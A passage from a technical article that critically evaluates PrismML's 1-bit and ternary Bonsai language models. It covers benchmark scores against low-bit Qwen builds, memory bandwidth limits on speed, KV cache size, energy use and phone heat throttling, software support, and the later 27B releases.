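| 1-bit Bonsai 8B | 1.16 GB | 65.5 | 0.92 | 71.8 | 1.09 |

Despite their names, Q3_K_M averages 4.0 bits per weight and Q2_K averages 3.2. Q3_K_M is a quarter of the original model's size and retains nearly all of its ability on these tests. Bonsai is 14 times smaller than the original but only 3.6 times smaller than Q3_K_M. On the three short tests, its density advantage is 11 times over the original and about 3 times over Q3_K_M.

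This comparison would have favored PrismML. On the three short tests, 1-bit Bonsai 8B averages 22 points more than IQ2_XXS at less than half the size, and on MATH-500 it scores twice as high. IQ2_XXS leads only on MMLU, by a small margin. Its MATH-500 score is low mainly because IQ2_XXS finished only 40 percent of its attempts, although 89 percent of the finished ones were correct. IQ2_M, which is 0.5 GB larger at 3.11 GB, scored 92.0 on the same test.

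Bonsai also compares well with more sophisticated 2-bit methods. *Beyond 4 bits* (2026) tested two of them, VPTQ and YAQA, on Qwen3-8B. They scored 64.4 and 68.6 on GSM8K, compared with Bonsai's 77.8 in the Microsoft researchers' test. On HumanEval, a coding test, they fell to 2.4 and 7.9, while Bonsai scored 61.0. YAQA scored slightly higher than Bonsai on the seven short-answer tests, 63.7 to 62.0. Both papers report almost the same scores for the full-precision model, so the results should be roughly comparable. The two methods were calibrated on reasoning and web text, and including more program code might have improved their results.

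All these comparisons start from Qwen3-8B, so they answer the developer's question. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (Galanti, Susskind and Malach, 2026) studied the same question with a 27B base model. It found that a 1-bit version needed two to four attempts at a programming task to match one attempt by the original. Tests were used to pick out a good answer from those attempts.

### What else fits in the same memory

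Someone with about 1.2 GB to spare could also use a smaller model at higher precision. In its launch post, PrismML charted 20 models between 1.2 and 16.4 GB and argued that Bonsai had shifted the Pareto frontier, the set of models that no other model beats on both size and score. But the chart used 16-bit sizes for the rivals, so the one closest in size to Bonsai 8B was Qwen3-0.6B, at 1.2 GB.

A 4-bit build of Qwen3-1.7B takes up 1.11 GB, slightly less than Bonsai 8B, and has almost three times as many weights as Qwen3-0.6B. Sukthanker and Cameron also tested this build and a 4-bit Qwen3-4B, which is close in size to the ternary Bonsai.

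| Test | Qwen3-1.7B, 4-bit | 1-bit Bonsai 8B | Ternary Bonsai 8B | Qwen3-4B, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 1.11 GB | 1.16 GB | 2.18 GB | 2.50 GB |
| Seven short-answer tests | 58.7 | 62.0 | 66.5 | 66.7 |
| MMLU | 55.7 | 57.8 | 64.4 | 68.3 |
| GSM8K | 66.0 | 77.8 | 82.8 | 84.8 |
| HumanEval | 33.5 | 61.0 | 62.2 | 70.1 |
| MATH-500, thinking on | 90.8 | 71.8 | 83.7 | 96.3 |

At about 1.1 GB, the better choice depends on the task. Bonsai is much better at writing short programs and clearly better at school mathematics. It leads by only two points on exam questions, although it has almost five times as many weights. When the models can reason at length, the smaller Qwen wins by 19 points. Even Qwen3-0.6B, in a 0.64 GB 8-bit build, scores 76.0 on MATH-500, four points more than Bonsai 8B. Qwen3-0.6B is far behind on everything else, with 41.7 on GSM8K and 20.1 on HumanEval.

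Bonsai's large advantage in density nearly disappears against the 4-bit Qwen3-1.7B. On the seven short-answer tests, Bonsai's density is 0.83 and Qwen's is 0.80. Bonsai's density is 1.4 times Qwen's on MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval together, but half of Qwen's on MATH-500.

With 2.5 GB available, the 4-bit Qwen3-4B is the better choice. It is 15 percent larger than Ternary Bonsai 8B but scores higher on every test in the table, though only by 0.2 points on the short-answer tests. On MATH-500, it also beats every low-bit build of Qwen3-8B in the previous table, including three that are larger.

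These results bear on the old question in quantization of whether to fill a given amount of memory with many coarse weights or fewer precise ones. *Variable Bit-width Quantization* (Ogilvy, 2026) cites Tim Dettmers and Luke Zettlemoyer, who found 4 bits to be the best compromise. Ogilvy argues that a model loses information it needs below roughly 3.5 to 4 bits per weight. The Microsoft researchers' results support this for long reasoning, but Bonsai 8B is a counterexample for short tasks, where it beats a 4-bit model of the same size.

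Ogilvy proposes training models with low-bit weights from the start, so that the models can have more weights. In one experiment, a low-bit model with 1.46 billion weights matched a full-precision model with 593 million while using about 3.7 times less storage. This comparison has the same weakness as PrismML's, because it doesn't account for compressing the full-precision model. That model takes up 1.19 GB, so the low-bit one needs about 0.32 GB. Compressing the full-precision model to 4 bits per weight would reduce it to 0.30 GB, not counting scale factors. If it kept its quality, the low-bit model would have no size advantage.

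### Comparisons by users

After the ternary release, a user called armanj compared the new models with Qwen3.5, a newer family than the one Bonsai came from, and posted a summary on Hacker News. Ternary Bonsai 8B was about as accurate as Qwen3.5-4B. The smaller Bonsai models did better for their size:

- Ternary Bonsai 1.7B scored 65.1 percent with a 462 MiB file (0.48 GB), 12 points more than Qwen3.5-0.8B, whose file was about 5 percent larger.
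- Ternary Bonsai 4B scored 83.0 percent at 1.1 GiB (1.2 GB), within two points of Qwen3.5-4B at 40 percent of its size.

The Qwen3.5 files must also have been low-bit builds, because Qwen3.5-0.8B would take up about 1.6 GB at 16 bits, three times the size that armanj's figures imply. The test therefore comes closer than PrismML's launch table to showing which model is best for a given amount of memory, and Bonsai does better at around half a gigabyte. By PrismML's measure, the densities at that size are about 2.2 for Bonsai and 1.5 for Qwen. The 8B model compares less favourably. It was about as accurate as Qwen3.5-4B, so it can have scored only about two points higher than Ternary Bonsai 4B, at almost twice the size.

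This "quick benchmark", as armanj called it, covered only the ternary models. For models of around half a gigabyte, the Microsoft researchers' results again depend on the task. Ternary Bonsai 1.7B scored 60.0 on GSM8K, compared with 33.9 for a 4-bit Qwen3-0.6B of 0.40 GB. On MATH-500 with thinking on, the Qwen model scored higher, 69.2 to 46.4.

Another user, philipp-gayret, tested the ternary release on an Nvidia Spark, a small desktop computer for AI work. A 4-bit build of Google's Gemma 4 E4B "did much better" at using tools and running agents, but ran at about 70 percent of Bonsai's speed. The user gave no scores or file sizes, so the test doesn't show which model does more with the same memory. The Spark has 128 GB of memory, enough for much larger models than either of these, so Bonsai's smaller file gave it little advantage there apart from speed.

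## Memory, speed and energy on phones and laptops

Bonsai 8B's weights are about 14 times smaller than a full-precision model's. On the same hardware, it generates text 5 to 8 times faster than the full-precision model but reads prompts at almost the same speed. The press release's figure of 8 times matches PrismML's text-generation test on a Mac with an M4 Pro chip and the MLX software.

### How memory limits speed

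Since every generated token requires a pass through nearly all the weights, a chip's memory bandwidth, the amount of data it can read per second, sets a maximum speed:

maximum tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ size of the weights

Apple (2024) gives the M4 Pro's bandwidth as 273 GB per second, and the MLX version of Bonsai 8B takes up 1.28 GB:

Full precision: 273 ÷ 16.38 = 17 tokens per second

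Bonsai 8B: 273 ÷ 1.28 = 213 tokens per second

PrismML measured 16 and 131. The full-precision model runs at about 96 percent of its limit and Bonsai at 61 percent.

The same thing happens on Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for desktop computers. Its memory has 384 data lines that each carry 21 billion bits per second, for a total of 1,008 GB per second. The table gives all speeds in tokens per second. The measured speeds come from PrismML's two model cards, one of them in Hagwell's copy.

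| Hardware and software | FP16 limit | FP16 measured | Bonsai limit | Bonsai measured | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M4 Pro, MLX | 17 | 16 | 213 | 131 | 8.4 |
| M4 Pro, llama.cpp | 17 | 16 | 237 | 85 | 5.4 |
| RTX 4090, llama.cpp | 62 | 59 | 877 | 368 | 6.2 |

On the M4 Pro with MLX, the speedup is smaller than the reduction in size because both models spend roughly 3 milliseconds per token on work other than reading the weights, such as the attention calculations and starting the kernels for 252 weight matrices. The full-precision model needs about 62 milliseconds per token, of which reading the weights takes 60. Bonsai needs 7.6 milliseconds, of which reading takes 4.7, so the other work takes more than a third of its time.

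On the RTX 4090, the remaining time is 1.6 milliseconds for Bonsai and 0.7 milliseconds for the full-precision model. Unpacking the bits inside the kernels probably accounts for some of the difference.

Small matrices speed up least when their weights are compressed. khosravipasha timed a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, the size of Bonsai's larger attention projections, on an M4 Pro. The 1-bit kernel took 27 microseconds, although the chip could read the packed weights in about 10. The 2-bit and 4-bit kernels took 39 and 38 microseconds, so halving the data from four bits to two saved no time. This also limits the smaller Bonsai models. khosravipasha reported that the 4B and 1.7B models ran only 4 to 5 times faster than their full-precision versions. Even after a fix that made the 4B model about 15 percent faster, it generated 145 tokens per second, while the 8B model, with twice as many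 weights, generated 113.

That 113 tokens per second is also lower than the 131 PrismML published at launch. khosravipasha's later runs of the 8B model ranged from 113 to 116, and khosravipasha didn't explain the difference. A Mac user will probably get between 113 and 131 tokens per second on short texts.

PrismML's largest speedup is 23-fold, on a laptop with an RTX 3060 graphics card. The card has 6 GB of memory, so most of the full-precision model had to stay in the laptop's slower main memory, and that model ran at only 3.5 tokens per second. Bonsai fit on the card and ran at 81. The result shows how much a model slows down when it doesn't fit in the card's memory, but a 4-bit build would also have avoided most of that slowdown.

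For people who already use 4-bit builds, the gain on a Mac is much smaller than eightfold. MLX's 4-bit format usually averages 4.5 bits per weight, so an 8-billion-weight model would take up 4.6 GB and run at no more than 59 tokens per second on the M4 Pro. Bonsai's 131 tokens per second is 2.2 times that. The real advantage would be somewhat larger, because the 4-bit build would not quite reach its limit either.

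### Reading the prompt

Smaller weights help little in prompt processing, where arithmetic is the main limit. PrismML measured these speeds, in tokens per second, with prompts of 512 tokens on the Mac and the RTX 4090:

| Hardware and software | Comparison model | Comparison speed | Bonsai 8B | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M4 Pro, MLX | FP16 | 434 | 472 | 9% |
| M4 Pro, llama.cpp | FP16 | 490 | 498 | 2% |
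| RTX 4090, llama.cpp | FP16 | 10,453 | 11,809 | 13% |
| iPhone 17 Pro Max, MLX | 4-bit | 348 | 377 | 8% |

The effect on a user depends on how long the input is compared with the answer. Suppose someone asks for a 300-token summary of a 10,000-token report, roughly 7,500 words. At PrismML's speeds for the M4 Pro with MLX, the times would be:

| | FP16 | Bonsai 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the report | 23 seconds | 21 seconds |
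| Writing the summary | 19 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Total | 42 seconds | 23 seconds |

Bonsai finishes 1.8 times as fast. For a 50-token question with a 300-token answer, it would finish almost 8 times as fast. Bonsai is good enough for summarizing documents, but that is one of the tasks where its speedup is smallest.

In PrismML's launch demonstration on an M4 Pro, a simulated agent summarized and assigned support tickets. Bonsai completed 50 tickets in the time a full-precision model needed for 6, or 8.3 times as many. Since Bonsai reads prompts only slightly faster than the full-precision model, nearly all of the time must have gone into generating text. An agent that had to read long files before each short action would gain much less, unless the program kept the KV cache from earlier steps and processed only the new text.

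Speed on a phone can depend more on the software than on the weights. PrismML's model card lists the Samsung S25 Ultra at 19.6 tokens per second for generation and 30.4 for prompt processing, compared with 377 for prompt processing on the iPhone. At those rates, the 10,000-token report would take five and a half minutes to read on the Samsung and 27 seconds on the iPhone. Prompt processing is normally many times faster than generation, so the low figure suggests that the Samsung kernels were far from finished.

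### The memory and time that long texts need

The 1.15 GB in PrismML's announcement covers only the weights. The KV cache needs memory too, and its size follows from the dimensions in PrismML's documentation. For every token, each of the 36 layers stores two lists, a key and a value, for each of its 8 key-value heads. Each list has 128 numbers, and each number takes up two bytes at full precision:

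2 × 36 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 147,456 bytes, or about 147 KB per token

65,536 tokens × 147,456 bytes = 9.7 GB

The cache becomes larger than the weights after about 7,800 tokens. At the maximum length, it is more than eight times their size, and the two together need 10.8 GB, not counting temporary results.

PrismML's demo instructions give similar estimates of total memory, at about 2.5 GB for 8,192 tokens, 5.9 GB for 32,768 and 10.5 GB for 65,536. The last figure is slightly below the calculated one, probably because PrismML used binary gigabytes (GiB), which are 7 percent larger than ordinary gigabytes.

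Storing the cache in fewer bits saves much of this memory. On Hacker News, the user freakynit reported that Bonsai 8B used about 4 GiB on a server with room for 65,500 tokens and a 4-bit cache. llama.cpp's 4-bit cache format averages 4.5 bits per number, including its scales, so the cache should take 2.7 GB. Adding the weights brings the total to 3.9 GB, or 3.6 GiB, which leaves a plausible 0.4 GiB for temporary results. nl used this server for the SQL test.

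The Decoder's *Bonsai 27B is a full open reasoning model* reports, citing PrismML, that an iPhone with 12 GB of memory lets a single app use only about 6 GB. Bonsai's 1.28 GB of weights would leave 4.7 GB, enough for a full-precision cache of about 32,000 tokens. A 4.6 GB low-bit build would leave room for about 9,500 tokens. Temporary results would reduce both numbers, but Bonsai could still handle a text several times as long as the low-bit build could. For discussing long documents on a phone, this may matter more than the extra speed.

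Long texts also slow generation, because the processor must read the cache as well as the weights for each new token. oMLX's *Bonsai-8B 1bit*, a page of user-submitted results for a program that runs models on Macs, shows the effect on a Mac with Apple's M5 chip. Apple's *MacBook Pro Technical Specifications* lists the chip's memory bandwidth as 153 GB per second. The limits below are that bandwidth divided by the combined size of the weights and a full-precision cache.

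| Length of text | KV cache | Limit, tokens per second | Measured, tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 tokens | 0.15 GB | 107 | 62 |
| 4,096 tokens | 0.60 GB | 81 | 49 |
| 8,192 tokens | 1.21 GB | 61 | 39 |
| 16,384 tokens | 2.42 GB | 41 | 28 |
| 32,768 tokens | 4.83 GB | 25 | 17 |
| 65,536 tokens | 9.66 GB | 14 | 9 |

At every length, Bonsai ran at 58 to 70 percent of the limit, so the size of the cache explains most of the slowdown. By 8,192 tokens, the model had already lost more than a third of its speed. freakynit saw the same trend on an RTX 3090, where generation fell from 190 to 135 tokens per second when the input grew from 700 to about 6,400 tokens.

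A full-precision model of this design would have an equally large cache, so Bonsai's advantage shrinks as the text gets longer. At 65,536 tokens, the full-precision model would read 26.0 GB for each token and Bonsai would read 10.9 GB. Bonsai could then be about 2.4 times as fast, compared with 8.4 times in PrismML's short test.

The M5 results also show that the maximum context length is impractical on a small device. At this length, the program's memory use peaked at 15.9 GB, considerably more than the weights and cache alone. Prompt processing slowed to 252 tokens per second, so a user would wait more than four minutes for the first word of the answer.

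PrismML also expects savings in data centres, where servers usually generate text for many users at once. Such a server reads each weight once for the whole group, which removes much of the speed benefit of small weights. On the M5, four simultaneous requests produced 70 tokens per second in total, only slightly more than the 62 from a single request. When processing 32 tokens at a time, khosravipasha's 1-bit kernels were only 1.5 to 2.0 times faster than full precision. Servers would still have more memory for users' caches. A 24 GB card has 22.8 GB left after loading Bonsai, compared with 7.6 GB after loading the full-precision weights, so it can hold three times as many conversations of the same length.

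### Speed on an iPhone

The full-precision model does not fit on an iPhone, so PrismML compared Bonsai with a 4-bit version on the iPhone 17 Pro Max. Bonsai generated 44 tokens per second, 3.1 times as many as the 4-bit version's 14. If the 4-bit version took up 4.6 GB, it was 3.6 times the size of Bonsai, so the gain in speed was again somewhat smaller than the reduction in size.

This is the most useful of PrismML's speed comparisons because people could run the alternative, and it makes the gain look more modest. Fourteen tokens are about ten words, and most people read four or five words per second, so a reader could not keep up with either model. The speed difference between the models matters more when nobody reads every word, such as when an agent writes tool calls or a model reasons at length before answering.

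Smaller models run faster. According to bopi-bot, the technical paper gives 130 tokens per second for Bonsai 1.7B on an iPhone. PrismML's *Bonsai 27B mlx 1bit* reports about 11 tokens per second for the later 27-billion-weight model on the iPhone 17 Pro Max.

### Energy per token

PrismML measured energy in milliwatt-hours (mWh) per generated token. One mWh is 3.6 joules, enough to run a one-watt light for 3.6 seconds.

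| Hardware and software | Comparison model | Comparison energy | Bonsai 8B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M4 Pro, MLX | FP16 | 0.415 mWh | 0.074 mWh | 5.6 |
| M4 Pro, llama.cpp | FP16 | 0.471 mWh | 0.091 mWh | 5.1 |
| RTX 4090, llama.cpp | FP16 | 1.134 mWh | 0.276 mWh | 4.1 |
| iPhone 17 Pro Max, MLX | 4-bit | about 0.143 mWh | about 0.068 mWh | 2.1 |

These results support the launch claim of 4 to 5 times better energy efficiency, as long as the comparison is with full precision. On the iPhone, Bonsai used a little less than half as much energy as the 4-bit model.

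The savings come entirely from finishing sooner. bopi-bot's summary of the technical paper gives the power draw on the M4 Pro with MLX as 31.9 watts for Bonsai and 23.3 watts for the full-precision model. With 1-bit weights, the chip spends less time waiting for data and also has to unpack it, so more of its circuits are active at once. Energy per token is power divided by speed:

Full precision: 23.3 watts ÷ 16 tokens per second = 1.46 joules, or 0.40 mWh

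Bonsai 8B: 31.9 watts ÷ 131 tokens per second = 0.24 joules, or 0.068 mWh

Both results are slightly below the published values. Bonsai's result would match its published value if the model had generated 120 tokens per second during the energy test, a speed closer to khosravipasha's later measurements than to the advertised 131.

### Heat and battery life

For a laptop with a fan, drawing 32 watts instead of 23 is a minor drawback. A phone has to get rid of its heat through its case. The iPhone figures imply the following power draw:

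Bonsai 8B: 0.068 mWh × 3.6 × 44 tokens per second = 10.8 watts

4-bit model: 0.143 mWh × 3.6 × 14 tokens per second = 7.2 watts

Almost 11 watts is a lot for a phone. *LLM Inference at the Edge* (Tummalapalli, Pal and colleagues, 2026) puts the maximum for the slightly older iPhone 16 Pro at about 10 watts. The figure for Bonsai may be inaccurate, because PrismML estimated it with software, Apple's Xcode Power Profiler, and did not measure the current. *Sustainability Is Not Linear* (2026) says such estimates can be wrong during long runs, because the processor's speed keeps changing as the phone heats up.

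An iPhone slows its processor when it gets too hot. PrismML has not published speeds for long runs of Bonsai 8B on a phone, but tests of other models suggest a large drop. Tummalapalli and colleagues ran a 4-bit model with 1.5 billion weights on an iPhone 16 Pro, using the same MLX software. The phone generated an 819-token essay 20 times, with one-second breaks. It lost about 40 percent of its peak speed within three essays and settled near 24 tokens per second. A Samsung S24 Ultra, running the same model with different software, lost only about 15 percent over the 20 runs but was much slower, at around 10 tokens per second.

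In *iPhone on-device LLM*, Majima measured a steeper decline on an iPhone 17 Pro. A 4-bit MLX version of Google's Gemma 4 E2B slowed from 48 tokens per second to 18 over ten minutes of continuous use. It was 10 percent slower after 5 seconds and 25 percent slower after 35. If PrismML used its standard 128-token test on the phone, Bonsai would have finished in about 3 seconds, before much heat could build up.

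If Bonsai kept 38 percent of its speed, as Gemma did, it would settle at about 17 tokens per second. A rough calculation from energy use gives a similar result. If the phone can shed 4 watts of heat continuously, Bonsai could generate 16 tokens per second at 0.245 joules per token, and the 4-bit model could generate 8 at 0.515 joules. Both numbers may be too low, because the chip would probably use less energy per token at lower speeds. Once heat limits the phone, Bonsai's speed advantage over the 4-bit model falls from 3.1 to about 2.1 times, because speed then depends on energy per token.

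Majima also tested the Neural Engine, a separate part of Apple's chips for machine learning. Gemma started there at 33 tokens per second and slowed to 22 after ten minutes, by which point it was faster than the MLX version running on the graphics processor. On a Mac, the Neural Engine drew about half as much power as the graphics processor, which explains why it heated up more slowly. MLX does not use the Neural Engine, so PrismML's current iPhone version of Bonsai can't benefit from it.

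Phones regain their speed quickly between tasks. *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* (2026) studied training, which is more demanding than generation, and found that every run lost about half its speed, mostly within minutes. The phone recovered within minutes after training stopped. Bonsai will therefore run close to its advertised speed when someone asks it an occasional question, but not when an agent uses it in the background for half an hour. *Sustainability Is Not Linear* suggests that apps should switch to a smaller model or write shorter answers when the phone gets hot. Bonsai 1.7B could serve as the smaller model, though its quality is considerably lower.

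Short answers use little of a phone's battery. The iPhone 17 Pro Max battery holds roughly 19 Wh, and a 300-token answer uses about 20 mWh, or 0.1 percent of a full charge, not counting the screen or prompt processing. Continuous generation at 44 tokens per second would empty the battery in about an hour and three quarters. A 32,000-token reasoning attempt, the limit in Sukthanker and Cameron's mathematics tests, would use more than a tenth of the charge. At 17 tokens per second it would take half an hour, and longer once the growing KV cache slowed generation further.

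### Software for running the model

A program without kernels for 1-bit weights either rejects the file or expands the weights to a larger format. The user may not notice the expansion, but the model loses its advantage in speed and memory, as PrismML's *Formats & Runtime Support* points out. If Bonsai 8B takes up 16 GB of memory with a short prompt, that is a sign that the program has expanded the weights.

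At launch, the standard versions of llama.cpp and MLX had no such kernels, so users had to install PrismML's modified versions. Popular apps that include the standard versions could not run Bonsai either. Several Hacker News users could not load it in LM Studio, a desktop app for running models. On the iPhone, people could use Locally AI, an app whose developers worked with PrismML.

One user followed PrismML's instructions for the llama.cpp fork and got gibberish, because the instructions left out the step of switching to the branch with the 1-bit kernels. The correct branch still produced gibberish on the user's processor until they fixed the number-conversion bug described earlier. The model worked on Nvidia graphics chips throughout, so PrismML may have tested the processor version less thoroughly.

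Speed on ordinary processors was also poor at first. A user with a 2018 laptop and no separate graphics card got 0.6 tokens per second, about one word every two seconds. The fork's 1-bit kernel did not use AVX2, a set of instructions on Intel and AMD processors that apply one operation to many numbers at once. The user added AVX2 support and reached about 12 tokens per second with the same model and laptop.

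Two days after the launch, ikawrakow added AVX2 kernels to a separate version of llama.cpp. With them, Bonsai 4B generated 141 tokens per second on a 64-core workstation processor alone, about as many as khosravipasha measured on the M4 Pro's graphics processor.

The main llama.cpp project added support over the next few months. By May 2026 it had 1-bit kernels for processors in general, for Apple and Nvidia graphics chips, and for Vulkan, a system that works with graphics chips from many manufacturers. An outside contributor wrote the Vulkan version. Faster kernels for Intel and AMD processors were still under review then, but the project had accepted them by July. According to PrismML's October documentation, 1-bit Bonsai 8B runs on standard llama.cpp. Apps that include their own copy of llama.cpp can run the model once they update to a recent enough version.

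MLX support has taken longer. khosravipasha withdrew the proposed 1-bit kernels in March and resubmitted them on launch day, along with separate kernels for iPhones and iPads (khosravipasha, 2026). In July, PrismML still listed the Mac kernels as pending in its documentation and told users to install its fork. In its November documentation, PrismML states that the newer Bonsai 2 models need no fork but refers users of earlier models to a separate guide. Mac users who want to avoid the fork can run 1-bit Bonsai 8B in llama.cpp, where PrismML measured 85 tokens per second, compared with 131 in MLX.

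## The later Bonsai models: ternary weights and 27 billion parameters

On 16 April 2026, sixteen days after the launch, PrismML released a second set of models whose weights have three possible values instead of two. In July it compressed a much larger model into both formats. These releases bear on whether one bit per weight is the best choice and whether the method works on larger models, two questions that Bonsai 8B left open.

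| Release | Models | Base | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March | Bonsai 8B, 4B, 1.7B | Qwen3 | binary |
| 16 April | Ternary Bonsai 8B, 4B, 1.7B | Qwen3 | ternary |
| 14 July | Bonsai 27B | Qwen3.6 | binary and ternary |
| 17 September | Bonsai 2 27B | Qwen3.8 | ternary |
| 15 October | Bonsai 2 9B, 4B, 2B | Qwen3.5 | ternary |
| 24 November | Bonsai 2.5 27B | Qwen3.8 | ternary |

### What a zero adds

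A ternary weight can be +s, −s or zero. The simplest rule rounds each weight to the nearest of the three, so any weight with magnitude below s/2 becomes zero. For the group of eight weights used earlier, the best scale s rises from 0.0155 to 0.0220 because it no longer has to represent the small weights.

| Original weight | Binary | Ternary | Input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0173 | 0.0155 | 0.0220 | 2 |
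| −0.0042 | −0.0155 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.0310 | 0.0155 | 0.0220 | 3 |
| −0.0226 | −0.0155 | −0.0220 | −1 |
| 0.0030 | 0.0155 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.0118 | 0.0155 | 0.0220 | 1 |
| −0.0275 | −0.0155 | −0.0220 | 1 |
| −0.0066 | −0.0155 | 0 | 2 |

The ternary weights give a sum of 0.1320, 2 percent above the correct 0.1291, while the binary weights gave one 16 percent too low. The squared error falls from 30 to 11 percent of the sum of the squared weights. For weights that follow a bell curve, it falls from 36 to 19 percent, and about 46 percent of the weights become zero.

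Choosing among three values takes log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits. With the group scale, a ternary weight needs

1.585 + 16/128 = 1.71 bits

compared with 1.125 for a binary one. But a file can't store 1.585 bits for a single weight. The easy solution is to give each weight two bits and leave one of the four patterns unused, which costs 2.125 bits per weight. PrismML did this in its first ternary models. A tighter method puts five weights in each byte, because five ternary values have 3⁵ = 243 combinations and a byte has 256. A group of 128 weights then takes up 26 bytes, plus two for the scale, or 1.75 bits per weight. PrismML's newer PTQ1_0 format probably works this way. According to PyTorchKR's *Ternary Bonsai 2 27B* (2026), it reduced the 27B download in September from 7.2 to 5.93 GB, which is 1.76 bits per weight.

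A binary model can have about 1.5 times as many weights as a ternary model in the same memory. A fair test of the two formats would therefore compare, for example, a binary 12B model with a ternary 8B model. In its tables, PrismML compares models with equal numbers of weights, so the ternary model uses more memory and should almost always do better.

### What Ternary Bonsai 8B gained

Ternary Bonsai 8B averages 75.5 on PrismML's benchmarks, according to a summary by daily.dev, a news service for developers. The 1-bit version averaged 70.5 and Qwen3-8B averaged 79.3. Allowing zero as a third weight value thus closed a little over half of the gap between the 1-bit model and Qwen3-8B, raising the average from 89 to 95 percent of Qwen3-8B's.

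Sukthanker and Cameron's tests of both versions support this. The ternary model scored 1 point more than the 1-bit model on HumanEval, 5 more on GSM8K and 12 more on MATH-500 with thinking mode on. The extra precision evidently helps most in long reasoning, the 1-bit model's greatest weakness.

According to PrismML's press release (2026), this improvement requires about 600 MB of additional memory, 1.75 GB instead of 1.15 GB. That assumes perfect packing. The file that Sukthanker and Cameron tested used two bits per weight and took up 2.18 GB, about 1 GB more than the 1-bit file. Ternary Bonsai 8B is also slower, generating 82 tokens per second on an M4 Pro, compared with the 131 that PrismML measured for the 1-bit model.

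In the same release, Hassibi called intelligence density "a defining metric of next-generation AI". By that measure the new model was a step backwards, even at its ideal size:

−ln(0.245) / 1.75 = 0.80 per GB

The 1-bit model scored 1.06 on density, PrismML's own measure, which was higher than the ternary version's score. The binary version of the later 27B model also scores higher than its ternary counterpart. The company nevertheless went on to choose ternary weights.

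### Bonsai 27B

Qwen3.6 27B, the base of Bonsai 27B, has more than three times as many weights as Qwen3-8B and can also process images. PrismML stored the part that reads images at 4 bits and the language model in binary or ternary form throughout. It tested both versions on 15 benchmarks with thinking mode on. PrismML published these averages:

| Category | Qwen3.6 27B | Ternary | 1-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
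| Mathematics | 95.3 | 93.4 | 91.7 |
| Coding | 88.7 | 86.0 | 81.9 |
| Knowledge | 83.1 | 77.0 | 73.4 |
| Agents and tool calling | 80.0 | 74.0 | 66.0 |
| Following instructions | 78.4 | 71.8 | 65.8 |
| Vision | 72.6 | 65.2 | 59.6 |
| All 15 benchmarks | 85.0 | 80.5 | 76.1 |

PrismML said that "tool calling stays within a few points of full precision". The ternary model lost 6 points, which stretches "a few", and the 1-bit model lost 14, failing 34 percent of the time compared with 20 percent for the base model. PrismML intended the 1-bit model for phones, and its announcement is largely about agents that make hundreds of calls in a row.

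The ternary model's losses differed between the two tests in the tool-calling average. BFCL v3 mostly checks individual function calls. In τ²-Bench, the model acts as a customer service agent, talking to a simulated customer and using tools over many turns. According to the scores on PrismML's download page, the ternary model lost 2.7 points on BFCL v3 and 9.3 on τ²-Bench. This pattern of larger losses on longer tasks became much clearer in the next release.

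The method scaled from 8 to 27 billion weights without larger losses. The 1-bit versions retained 89 and 90 percent of their base models' average scores, and the ternary versions both retained 95 percent, though the tests differed between the two sizes. The improvement was larger in competition mathematics. In the Microsoft researchers' tests, 1-bit Bonsai 8B scored 13 percent on AIME, compared with 71 percent for its base. According to Neurohive, the 1-bit 27B model scored above 87 percent on the 2025 and 2026 competitions, compared with 93 percent for its base. Larger models may tolerate rounding better, as Malik and colleagues suspected. PrismML may also have prepared the 27B model for long reasoning, since it had tested the 8B model only with thinking off. The two explanations can't be separated because the training method is undisclosed.

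### Ordinary low-bit builds of the same model

This time PrismML compared its models with low-bit builds, which it had left out of the 8B launch. The scores on its download page are averages over the same 15 benchmarks.

| Version of Qwen3.6 27B | Bits per weight | Size | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 16 | 54 GB | 85.07 |
| "4-bit" build (Q4_K_XL) | 5.2 | 17.6 GB | 84.99 |
| "2-bit" build (IQ2_XXS) | 2.8 | 9.4 GB | 72.73 |
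| Ternary Bonsai | 1.71 | 5.9 GB ideal, 7.2 GB actual | 80.49 |
| 1-bit Bonsai | 1.125 | 3.9 GB | 76.11 |

Below 10 GB, Bonsai is clearly better, since both versions beat the 2-bit build and take up less space. A casual test of general knowledge would miss the 2-bit build's weakness in math. That build scored 88.9 on MMLU-Redux, slightly above Ternary Bonsai's 88.1, but only 57.5 on AIME 2026, where the ternary model scored 87.5.

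The 4-bit build lost almost nothing, so for someone with enough memory to run it, speed is the only reason in the table to switch. PrismML also included no builds between 2.8 and 5.2 bits. In the tests of Qwen3-8B, IQ2_XXS was unusually poor, and a slightly larger 2-bit build did far better on mathematics. A 3-bit build of the 27B model would probably have scored close to the full-precision model at around 12 GB.

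The table also leaves out smaller models. A model with about 9 billion weights would fit in 5.9 GB at 5.2 bits per weight. PrismML pointed out that 1-bit Bonsai 27B takes up less space than a 2-billion-weight model at full precision, but few people would run the smaller model at full precision if memory were scarce.

### A 27B model on a phone

The ternary version takes up 7.2 GB, but an app can use only about 6 GB on a 12 GB iPhone, so PrismML made the 1-bit version for phones. The 1-bit weights take up about 4.2 GB in Apple's MLX format, including redundant biases. PrismML reports that temporary results take up about 1.3 GB on the devices it measured. If a phone needs the same amount for them, about 0.5 GB remains for the cache.

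That half gigabyte holds more text than it would with Bonsai 8B, because only 16 of the 64 layers in Qwen3.6 27B have a cache that grows. The other layers summarize earlier text in a memory of fixed size. Each token adds 66 KB, compared with 147 KB in the 8B model, so half a gigabyte holds about 7,600 tokens, or about 30,000 if the app compresses the cache to 4 bits. Neurohive reports that compressing the cache changed Bonsai's token probabilities 12 to 15 times less than it changed the full-precision model's, when each model processed text it had written itself. A model with very coarse weights seems to be less sensitive to further rounding.

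PrismML reports about 11 tokens per second on an iPhone 17 Pro Max, which is fast enough to read along with. But the benchmark scores depend on thinking mode, in which the model may write thousands of tokens before it answers. Ten thousand tokens would take about 15 minutes and use about 15 percent of the battery, based on the 672 tokens per percent of charge in PrismML's battery test. The phone demonstration in the July announcement doesn't include the time needed to process the image, because the phone had done this beforehand. The caption describes the image data as "Cached & Prefilled".

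### A "practically lossless" model

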